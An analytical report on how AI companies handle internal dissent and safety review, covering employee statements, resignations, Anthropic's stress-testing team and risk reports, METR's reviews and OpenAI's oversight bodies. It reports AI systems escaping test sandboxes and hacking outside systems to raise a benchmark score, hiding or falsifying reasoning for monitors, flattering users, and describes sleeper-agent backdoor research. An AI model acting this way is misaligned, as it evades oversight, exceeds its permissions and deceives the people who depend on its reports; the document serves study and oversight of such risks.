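Investigators can use the record too, but disclosing it can harm internal debate and the people who dissent. When Congress wanted to see a dissent message about the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan, Just Security's *Congress Can Investigate the Afghanistan Withdrawal Without Compromising a Vital Dissent Channel* argued for keeping it confidential for these reasons. A reply, also in Just Security, argued that the administration's own summary of the withdrawal was too optimistic to replace the dissenters' arguments.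 Delaying publication can satisfy both sides, but the messages that the State Department released in 2018 were decades old, and after that long, objections inside an AI company to a model's release would have only historical value.

Dissenters can also encourage each other. In January 2017, more than 1,000 officials reportedly signed a message against President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. The message leaked, as had a 2016 message about Syria, and the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's “Dissent Channel”* (2017) found that the two leaks had helped prompt wider debate and scrutiny. Kopp thinks such mass messages are political statements that destroy the trust the channel needs. The White House spokesman said the signatories should "either get with the program, or they can go".

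The influence of dissent is hard to trace when any effect comes years later. Wikipedia's *Dissent Channel* reports that a 1992 message protesting American inaction in Bosnia is partly credited with the Dayton Accords, but the warring parties didn't reach that agreement until 1995, after much else had happened.

### Signs an outsider could check

No single fact can prove that a review is theatre, but several kinds of evidence can make it more or less likely.

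| Question | What would suggest theatre | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Was the decision still open when the review began? | The organisation had already announced a date, signed contracts or ruled out the alternatives | Some plans are easy to cancel even after an announcement |
| Who chose the reviewers? | The people who wanted approval | They may choose a real critic, as Kernan did with Van Riper |
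| Did anyone record the objections and answer them? | There is no record, or the replies only acknowledge receipt | A careful reply can follow a decision that was never in doubt |
| Has a review ever stopped or altered a plan? | None has | Staff may improve their plans before the review |
| What became of the objectors? | They lost jobs, promotions or access | Good treatment can also keep a dissenter quiet, as it may have done with Ball |

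The number of plans that reviewers stop is easy to misread. Suppose two companies each draw up 100 plans, of which 20 have a serious flaw. At one company, staff know the reviewers are weak and change nothing in advance. The reviewers stop one flawed plan, and 19 go ahead. At the other, staff expect a tough review and fix 18 of the flawed plans beforehand. The reviewers stop one of the remaining two, and the other goes ahead. Both companies can truthfully report that their reviewers stopped one plan in 100. An outsider would need to compare early drafts with the submitted plans, or ask staff what they had changed because they expected a review, to tell the two companies apart.

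The number of formal objections is just as ambiguous. Alfred Atherton, who ran the Foreign Service in 1984, told Bird that falling use of the Dissent Channel might be a sign of success, because people could express other views during ordinary policymaking. Michael Armacost, another senior official, said he didn't know whether the decline reflected orthodoxy or "fear of the consequences".

Individual stories about objectors also prove little, since Purcell's treatment and Boyatt's later promotions suggest opposite conclusions. A better test would compare the careers of people who objected with those of similar colleagues who didn't. Outsiders can't do this while the objectors' names are secret, and they rarely see early drafts. An AI company could let an independent auditor examine the names, the drafts and the dates of its decisions in confidence, and publish the auditor's findings about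 its review team or advisory board.

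## What employees of AI companies say they believe

In 2026, many people at frontier AI companies said publicly that they were worried about AI, so the optimism these safeguards are meant to correct isn't universal. It's harder to say what most employees think, because nearly all the evidence comes from people who chose to speak.

### The Pacing the Frontier statement

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause training.

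On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

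The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day and 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four of the company's other co-founders. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, Meta's chief AI scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer also signed. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the statement.

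A copy of the first day's list, saved by a GitHub user (akrolsmir, *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026), has 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, ranging from chief scientists to recruiters and sales staff. In February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) put OpenAI's workforce at fewer than 10,000 and that of Alphabet, Google's parent company, at nearly 200,000. Unless OpenAI had grown a lot by July, at least 3% of its staff signed on the first day. About 0.1% of Alphabet's staff did, but that figure means little because most of them don't work on frontier AI. If Anthropic had 5,000 employees, its 533 signatories would be 11% of them.

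These are small shares, but optimism homogeneity depends on the people who shape a company's decisions, and several of them signed.

### What a signature shows

The statement's signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Someone who gives alignment a 95% chance of success could still want a way to slow down in case it fails. Jan Leike, who thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable, and Evan Hubinger, who thinks the hard part is still to come, both signed, so a signature doesn't show which of them an employee agrees with.

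The signatories also gave different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that companies must coordinate "to survive". Shengjia Zhao of Meta was concerned that society might not be ready. Dawn Song, also of Meta, pointed to the danger of AI agents that can find and exploit software flaws, even if those agents do exactly what their users want. An Anthropic employee mentioned the liberties of the free world. *How to pace the US frontier*, written by forecasters for the AI Futures Project, notes that existential risk is only one of many possible reasons to want pacing.

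Critics suspected other motives. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists accusations of virtue signalling and regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Some critics also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves. Regulatory capture is a more plausible motive for executives than for junior engineers, though they may own shares too.

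### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the statement, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

Coxon argued that both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not accuse either of faking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such a decision alone.

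An Anthropic whistleblower had worked at the company for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he had criticised just as harshly. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the race would force it to. His account is therefore better evidence of what his colleagues believed than of any failure in Anthropic's safety procedures.

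Some of those colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger, whose team looks for flaws in Anthropic's safety work, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the risk at more than 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to do so. Two other safety researchers at Anthropic, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

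Amodei reportedly agreed too. The software blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) quotes him as telling CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." In a CBS News interview released the same day, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said, "We need to slow down." CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports that he had just published an essay warning that large groups of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months.

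Amodei and Coxon still disagreed about what to do. As paddo notes, Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Senior people at OpenAI expressed similar worries. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, wrote that a "genuine loss of control event" was entirely possible if no action was taken, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

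A figure like Hubinger's 10% doesn't by itself show whether someone is an alignment pessimist. It combines several estimates, and two people can reach the same total while disagreeing about alignment. In this invented example, each person multiplies three probabilities:

| | Superintelligence arrives within a decade | Alignment then fails | The failure kills everyone | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
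| First person | 80% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Second person | 25% | 80% | 50% | 10% |

The first person is fairly hopeful about alignment but expects superintelligence soon, while the second is pessimistic about alignment and expects it later. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet is more informative than the percentage, though the company may still find a plan.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

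By November 2026, employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing about whether their companies could safely release particular models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees no longer believed they could. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. They said that the strongest internal models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests, and that some models had hidden their reasoning or given a false account of it to satisfy human monitors.

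Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others thought the companies should stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work. In their replies, neither company disputed the account of what staff believed.

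This is more direct evidence of disagreement about decisions than the July statement, because it concerns models the companies already have. But "many employees" could mean dozens or thousands, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. Even an optimist about alignment might want to hold back a model for six months while researchers fix it.

The sources' view of executives seems to conflict with Coxon's. He wrote that executives choose their words to sound sensible in the press but "express fear privately". The two accounts may describe different executives. An executive could also fear superintelligence in general and still underestimate the faults of a model due for release next month. In that case, asking executives how worried they are about AI would be a poor way to judge how carefully they review a release.

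### Who speaks and who stays silent

Signing the July statement took little courage at Anthropic or OpenAI, since senior leaders had signed and both companies had endorsed it. Some employees may have signed because their leaders did, which would have made the staff look more worried than they were. Yet 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. They may have feared their managers, online abuse or harm to their job prospects.

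Talking to a reporter without permission is riskier, and employees with serious concerns have more reason to take that risk than satisfied employees do. Reporters also have more reason to look for worried employees. A resignation is rarer still and shows only what one person thought.

Public agreement can also grow for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Lichtenberg suggests that the response to Coxon was partly what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Coxon's posts received more than 100 million views, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024, but the larger audience doesn't make Coxon's warning more likely to be true. Paddo prefers another explanation, a preference cascade, in which people reveal what they already believed once others have done so. This fits Hubinger,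 who had published similar worries the year before. For colleagues who had said nothing before, it's hard to tell which explanation is right.

Most employees didn't sign, resign or speak publicly. Some presumably think their company is doing well, and others have no strong opinion or are afraid to give one. Some may have refused to sign because they wanted an immediate halt and thought the statement too weak. This group could therefore include both the most optimistic and the most pessimistic employees.

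A survey of randomly chosen staff would be much better evidence, as long as most of them answered. Suppose a company asks 1,000 randomly chosen employees whether current methods will probably fail to align AI much more capable than people, and 60% of those who reply say yes. With 400 replies, the true share among the 1,000 could be anywhere from 24% to 84%, depending on what the other 600 think. With 900 replies, it would be between 54% and 64%. Voluntary surveys can have much lower response rates. About one in ten of the AI experts invited to take Field's survey answered it.

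The survey should ask separately whether the company should release its next model and whether it should build such models at all, because people's answers to these questions may differ from their answers about alignment. An outside organisation could collect the answers so that managers never see who gave them. It should report senior staff's answers separately because senior staff have the most influence over decisions, but in groups large enough to hide individuals.

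### The belief that building is justified anyway

Many of the employees who have spoken publicly seem to believe that their company should keep building despite the danger, and most don't claim that alignment is easy. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Amodei told Good Morning America that a pause would be effective only if all the relevant companies and countries, including America's adversaries, agreed to it and others could verify their compliance.

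Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) reports that in January Amodei described AI as a "glittering prize" that made restraint very difficult. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also wrote that he believed deeply "in our ability to prevail". A leader can be frank about the risks and still hopeful about the outcome, so executives' public warnings don't rule out that they are uniformly optimistic.

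The argument for building frontier AI compares the risk if a careful company takes part with the risk if it leaves the field to others. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 15% with the company and 20% without it. Someone who found 15% horrifying could still conclude that the company should stay. But the company's presence might also make its rivals hurry. If the risk without it were only 12%, the same person should want it to leave. The answer depends on how rivals would behave, which the company can't learn by testing its own models better.

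Employees' shares, careers and reputations depend on the company continuing, so they may be quick to believe that its rivals are reckless. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. The argument for pushing ahead may still be right, and Coxon had only four months at Anthropic in which to judge it.

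The process that could fill a company with optimists could also fill it with people who think a careful company should build superintelligence before a careless one does. Alignment pessimists who accept this argument have a reason to stay, while those who reject it, as Coxon did, have a reason to leave. Some disagreement evidently remains, since some of the insiders in Mills's report wanted to stop training altogether.

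If this is the belief employees share, a red team that only attacks models won't test it. A company could hold a pre-mortem that starts from the assumption that its own participation made the race more dangerous. It could also check its beliefs about competitors. Before delaying a model, staff could predict what each rival would release in the meantime and how many customers the company would lose, and later compare those predictions with what happened.

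## Internal stress-testing and safety review in AI companies

Employees' worries affect a release only if they reach the people who decide on it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have staff who review their company's safety work, and Anthropic has published the most about its reviews. Anthropic's reviewers have corrected its risk reports and sped up at least one change in how it trains models, though it took questions from outsiders to speed up that change. None of the three companies has published how often internal reviewers have stopped a release.

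### A team whose job is to find failures

Evan Hubinger announced Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team in January 2024, with two colleagues as its first members. The company had told them to attack its alignment techniques and evaluations and to show by experiment how these could fail. If Anthropic's approach to alignment wasn't going to work, the team was supposed to prove that. Other staff would run the tests that determine when a model needs stronger safeguards, and Hubinger's team would assess whether the tests and safeguards were good enough.

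The team's best-known early result came from training "sleeper agents", models that inserted vulnerabilities into code when the prompt indicated that it was the following year. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, so developers couldn't rely on such training to fix a model that became deceptive in this way. The experiment didn't show that a model would become deceptive by itself, because the researchers had trained these models to behave this way.

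In the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger described two uses for deliberately flawed models. Developers who think they have a good argument that a powerful AI system is safe can check whether the same argument would wrongly clear a model they know to be flawed. If they have no such argument, they can use the flawed models to help persuade people that the danger is real and that a pause might be worthwhile. The second use is unusual because few companies pay staff to gather evidence for halting their main business.

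Still, a finding can be alarming without challenging a company's strategy. Anthropic was already investing in methods for examining models' inner workings, so evidence that ordinary training might not be enough fit its existing plans. A finding that those plans were also wrong would be a harder test.

Hubinger also thought it would be somewhat reassuring if the team searched hard and found nothing very dangerous. The better the team is at finding flaws, the more reassuring this would be. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the company's methods have a serious flaw, and the team would find such a flaw 60% of the time. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 15%. If the team would find such a flaw only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 26%.

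### The duty to ask for criticism

Anthropic's October 2024 update to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to ask internal teams for feedback on its reports about what a model could do and whether the safeguards were sufficient. Hubinger said in the talk that doing this review was one of his team's core responsibilities. The people who ran the tests and built the safeguards were the first line of defence, and his team was the second.

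Anthropic rewrote the framework in February 2026 but kept the duty. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out four steps for a risk report:

1. The company's experts assess the risks and write a draft.
2. Anthropic asks for "comprehensive internal feedback", particularly on weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for developing or releasing models.
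4. They send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

The rule about feedback doesn't specify the stress-testing team or any other, so Anthropic could comply by asking a less critical group. The board and the trust also normally see the criticism after the executives have decided, so objecting would mean reopening the decision.

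When Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from competitors' models, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. Many employees justify building frontier AI on similar grounds, so it makes sense to have people outside management check the argument.

The framework also makes it harder to hide a problem. At least 200 employees must receive the final report without redactions, and staff can anonymously report suspected violations of the policy. But a conclusion that an employee thinks is wrong may not count as a violation.

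### The pilot risk report

Anthropic first tried a full review of this kind in 2025, as practice for a duty that would apply to more capable models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the result in October. The review assessed Claude Opus 4, released that May, for what the company called sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe.

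Anthropic (2025) judged this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The case rested largely on three claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one interaction to the next.

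The report then examined nine routes to catastrophe, such as tampering with safety research or distorting decisions inside a government, and explained why each was unlikely.

*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), by the safety case's lead author, describes an original plan to make three largely independent arguments: that the model couldn't commit catastrophic sabotage, that it wouldn't try, and that the company would catch it if it did. Each would have backed up the others. But models could already do "a lot of quite scary things" if nobody was monitoring them, the team couldn't rule out rare lapses in behaviour, and no frontier company had all the monitoring it would need. The team ended up defending a weaker kind of argument, made up of a few dozen smaller claims that relied on one another.

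The work took about six months, much of it spent asking hundreds of people what would happen if a model misbehaved, who would notice and how fast they would respond. It also revealed gaps, such as a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three of the nine routes. Staff could find such gaps just by writing the argument down, before any reviewer criticised it.

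### What the two reviews found

Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler wrote the internal review for the stress-testing team. According to Bowman, the team had access to all the information the drafters had, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. It disputed some of the report's framings but agreed with its conclusion. Bowman and colleagues accepted most of the criticisms from both reviews. They thought more discussion could have settled some of the remaining disagreements, but chose to publish rather than wait.

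Anthropic published the internal review alongside the report, so anyone could read what its staff thought was wrong with the report. Reviewers who know their review will be published may be more careful to be fair, or more reluctant to embarrass their employer.

The outside reviewer was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk was low, but raised three issues it considered significant:

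- The claim that Opus 4 couldn't hide its reasoning applied only to complex tasks. Concealing a bad motive might be simple, so the claim gave less reassurance than Anthropic suggested.
- Opus 4 might have recognised that it was being tested more often than Anthropic thought, which would make its good behaviour in tests less informative.
- Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

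METR also questioned how much Anthropic could learn from its practice audits, in which auditors had found bad behaviour that researchers had planted in a model. METR said the planted behaviour was common, easy to trigger and surprising, so catching it was weak evidence that auditors would catch something rare or subtle. In terms of the earlier calculation, the exercises didn't establish whether Anthropic's chance of finding a real flaw was nearer 60% or 20%.

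None of these objections changed METR's conclusion, mainly because Opus 4 wasn't very capable and earlier models had behaved much as expected. Both reasons would be weaker for a much more capable model.

### The mistake that outside questions exposed

The most important correction concerned the reasoning that models write before they answer, which developers read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for revealing such intentions, the model may learn to leave them out, making the reasoning less useful as evidence.

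METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including some about whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that it might not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of the report and acknowledged "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions. It had already moved away from this kind of training in newer models, and credited METR with helping to speed up some of the changes.

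The stress-testing team had the same access as the drafters and a mandate to find this sort of problem, but evidently hadn't cleared it up. Perhaps colleagues too readily trusted each other's accounts of how the company trained its models. But METR's advantage may have been its method more than its independence, because a checklist requires a definite answer that others can verify, and an internal team could use the same checklist.

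METR couldn't verify everything. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check for inconsistencies, but had interviewed only one by the time it wrote its review. It found no substantial inconsistencies in that interview.

### The 2026 risk reports

Later in 2025, Anthropic promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It published the first, on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. Anthropic had concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold at which its framework required such a report, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. The stress-testing team reviewed the report, and METR (2026) received a draft of that review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

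Two weeks later, the rewritten framework replaced reports on single models with a broader report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's publicly available models and two kept for internal use. One section describes how the company reviews models before deploying them internally, which matters because a model can do damage inside a company before the public uses it.

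The August report also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, has no career or shares to protect, but it is a poor substitute for a human dissenter because it might share any hidden fault that Anthropic's training methods had left in the company's models. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, Claude did raise at least one awkward point, about whether training had made the alignment tests less trustworthy.

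Mowshowitz was impressed by how many mistakes Anthropic voluntarily disclosed. The company had accidentally trained a model on misaligned behaviour and had left some agents unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. It had also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training. METR's questions had brought the same kind of problem to light a year earlier, so the changes made then seem not to have prevented it from happening again.

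In another case, models had unintended access to the open internet during a test, and in three incidents they broke into real websites. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic didn't notice until trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Outsiders can't tell whether the stress-testing team missed this weakness or warned about it and was ignored.

Mowshowitz also complained that the drafters sometimes conceded an objection without changing their conclusion. They did allow for error in one place, rating the risk from misalignment "low" although their arguments implied it was very low. METR later assessed a different part of the report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

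### Review groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has a standing internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group, drawn from different parts of the company. The group examines reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them, and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and can reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the group's recommendation.

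Google DeepMind divides safety review among several councils. The company's chief operating officer has co-chaired its Responsibility and Safety Council, and co-founder Shane Legg has led its AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from very advanced AI. Under the February 2025 version of its safety framework, when a model reaches a warning level, the company prepares a plan for dealing with the danger. One or more councils, at Google DeepMind or its parent company, then review and approve the plan.

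| | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Staff whom the company asks for feedback | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the trust, which must approve if the case depends heavily on competitors' risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The board |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Councils that include senior managers | The councils approve the plan | The framework doesn't say |

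Google DeepMind's councils have the most formal power because they approve plans instead of only advising. But a council led by senior managers may share the outlook of the people whose work it reviews. OpenAI's arrangement makes it clearer who is responsible, since the chief executive has to accept or reject recommendations. It would be clearer still if the public could see which ones were rejected.

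### When testers' unease lost to the numbers

OpenAI has described one case in which it released an update despite internal doubts. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In an account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that the update had done well in its standard evaluations and that a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to a model before its release to get a sense of how it behaves, had said that something about it felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company went with the favourable figures over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

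The trial figures were weaker evidence than they looked because people often enjoy being flattered, so a sycophantic model can do well in a trial that measures what users like. OpenAI had also begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and thought this might have weakened the influences that had kept sycophancy in check. The trial and the training therefore both rewarded pleasing the user, while the testers judged the model on other grounds.

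Roger Boisjoly had a similar problem before the Challenger launch, when he could see a danger but couldn't quantify it. A company that lets measurements override impressions will tend to miss whatever it hasn't yet learned to measure. Letting impressions override measurements would also be a mistake, because some tester will feel uneasy about almost any model. A sensible compromise is to delay briefly when a tester has unexplained unease, while someone designs a test for it.

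OpenAI promised something close to this, saying it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence wasn't numerical, and would give more weight to hands-on testing. The episode is still a limited guide to decisions about catastrophic risk, because OpenAI could withdraw the update within days and its framework for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, didn't cover flattery.

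### How the reviewers do on the four tests

Anthropic's team does fairly well on the first test, independent dissent. Hubinger's worries are sincere, so he doesn't have to play devil's advocate. But Anthropic employs everyone on his team, and they may be freer to say that a safeguard is inadequate than to say that the company shouldn't be building such models at all. Too little is public about the opinions of reviewers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to judge those companies.

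On the second test, all three companies have a formal route from reviewers to senior decision-makers. Anthropic's is the most detailed because executives, and later the board, must receive the internal feedback as well as the report. The GPT-4o testers' doubts also reached the people deciding on the release, so the failure came at the next stage.

The third test, whether dissent can change the decision, is the hardest for Anthropic's risk reports to pass. The pilot report, which Anthropic had labelled a practice run, appeared five months after Opus 4's release. Anthropic planned to publish the Opus 4.6 report shortly after that model's launch. A review that finishes after a release can improve the next model's training or lead the company to withdraw the current one, but it can't prevent the release. Earlier checks on each model may be able to prevent one, but the public knows much less about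 them.

Companies sometimes hold models back. OpenAI scrapped the planned GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was deceptive. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. It is not public whether an internal review group asked for either decision, supported it or had been overruled on earlier models.

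On the fourth test, Anthropic's duty to seek internal criticism has survived a complete rewrite of the framework. That is encouraging, though asking for criticism is easier than acting on it. The Responsible Scaling Officer must ensure that the policy has enough resources, but the framework doesn't guarantee reviewers a set number of staff or amount of computing power. The same officer approves decisions about models, and so may have to decide how much to spend on people who criticise those decisions.

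### The objections that outsiders never see

Outsiders rarely see internal objections that succeed, because the company usually changes the plan or document before making it public. The company can also hide serious objections that it rejected, which makes it look as if there was less disagreement in its reviews than there was.

METR gave a rare glimpse of this process in a footnote. An earlier version of its review of the pilot report listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the published version listed 12, three of them significant. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues in the meantime, and some of the final 12 were new. The figures don't measure how many of the changes improved safety, since a company can resolve an issue by rewording a claim.

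No such figures are public for the stress-testing team's objections, or for those of the review groups at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A company could publish them once a model is out of date, when few of the details would help a competitor. At that point it could also disclose any releases the reviewers delayed and any advice the chief executive rejected.

Anthropic has promised to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it followed its framework's main procedures. The review will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic asked its staff for criticism and sent it to the chief executive, without finding out whether the criticism had ever changed a decision.

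## Boards, advisers and outside evaluators of AI companies

Outside advisers, trustees and visiting evaluators mostly don't depend on an AI company for their jobs, as its own reviewers do, so they should find it easier to object. But their power to act on objections varies a lot. OpenAI's advisers on well-being can only advise, while its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release and has formally asked for two delays. Outside evaluators can't stop anything, though in 2026 they gained much more access to the companies' internal work, on terms the companies largely set.

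### Councils that can only advise

Google announced an eight-member outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019, wanting a range of opinions. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member resigned, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before anyone could judge the quality of its advice.

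OpenAI's council on well-being has lasted longer. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of researchers who study how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. They advise the company, ask it questions and help define healthy use of AI. In an earlier description of the plan, OpenAI wrote that it "remains accountable for the choices we make". That division of responsibility is fair, but it means the council cannot stop a product.

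Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica, which surprised his own staff. The Decoder reports that the advisers warned against the feature, with talk of a "sexy suicide coach", and that Altman had suggested it would increase growth and revenue. In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely, though it still intended to release the feature eventually. It said it wanted to work on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay.

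The advisers may have contributed to the delay, but a company that had ignored them and run into technical trouble would also have delayed. OpenAI could have made the advisers' influence clearer by publishing their advice and its response.

Even less is public about OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, wrote to the council, the Safety and Security Committee and the internal Safety Advisory Group. They said all three bodies were responsible for overseeing safety, but didn't describe what the council could do in that role.

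### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and a nonprofit kept some control over it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring. One requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests in decisions about safety and security. Another lets the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee require safeguards, including halting a model's release.

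The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that it had twice "sort of formally requested" that the company delay a model, and that on many other occasions its questions or requests for data had held up a release. Kolter also said that the company hadn't resisted.

This is the best public evidence that an oversight body has changed release decisions at a frontier AI company. Kolter didn't give reasons for the delays or say how long they lasted, so it's hard to tell how disruptive they were for the company. A company might readily accept a week's delay to a minor model but resist a six-month delay to its most important one.

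Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, doubts that the committee would block a product worth billions of dollars. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, he worries that the committee's four members, all part-time directors, might lack the "intestinal fortitude" to resist the company and investors such as Microsoft. OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove Altman in November 2023, but that wasn't enough to keep him out.

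Paul Christiano has since joined the committee, so at least one person with a vote on halting releases sincerely doubts that alignment is on track, though he is only one of several members.

The committee is less independent than its position in the nonprofit suggests. As of September 2026, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The restructuring agreements gave OpenAI a year to appoint a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and after ten months it hadn't named one. It had added two directors to both boards, and each ran a business that was a prominent OpenAI customer. Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

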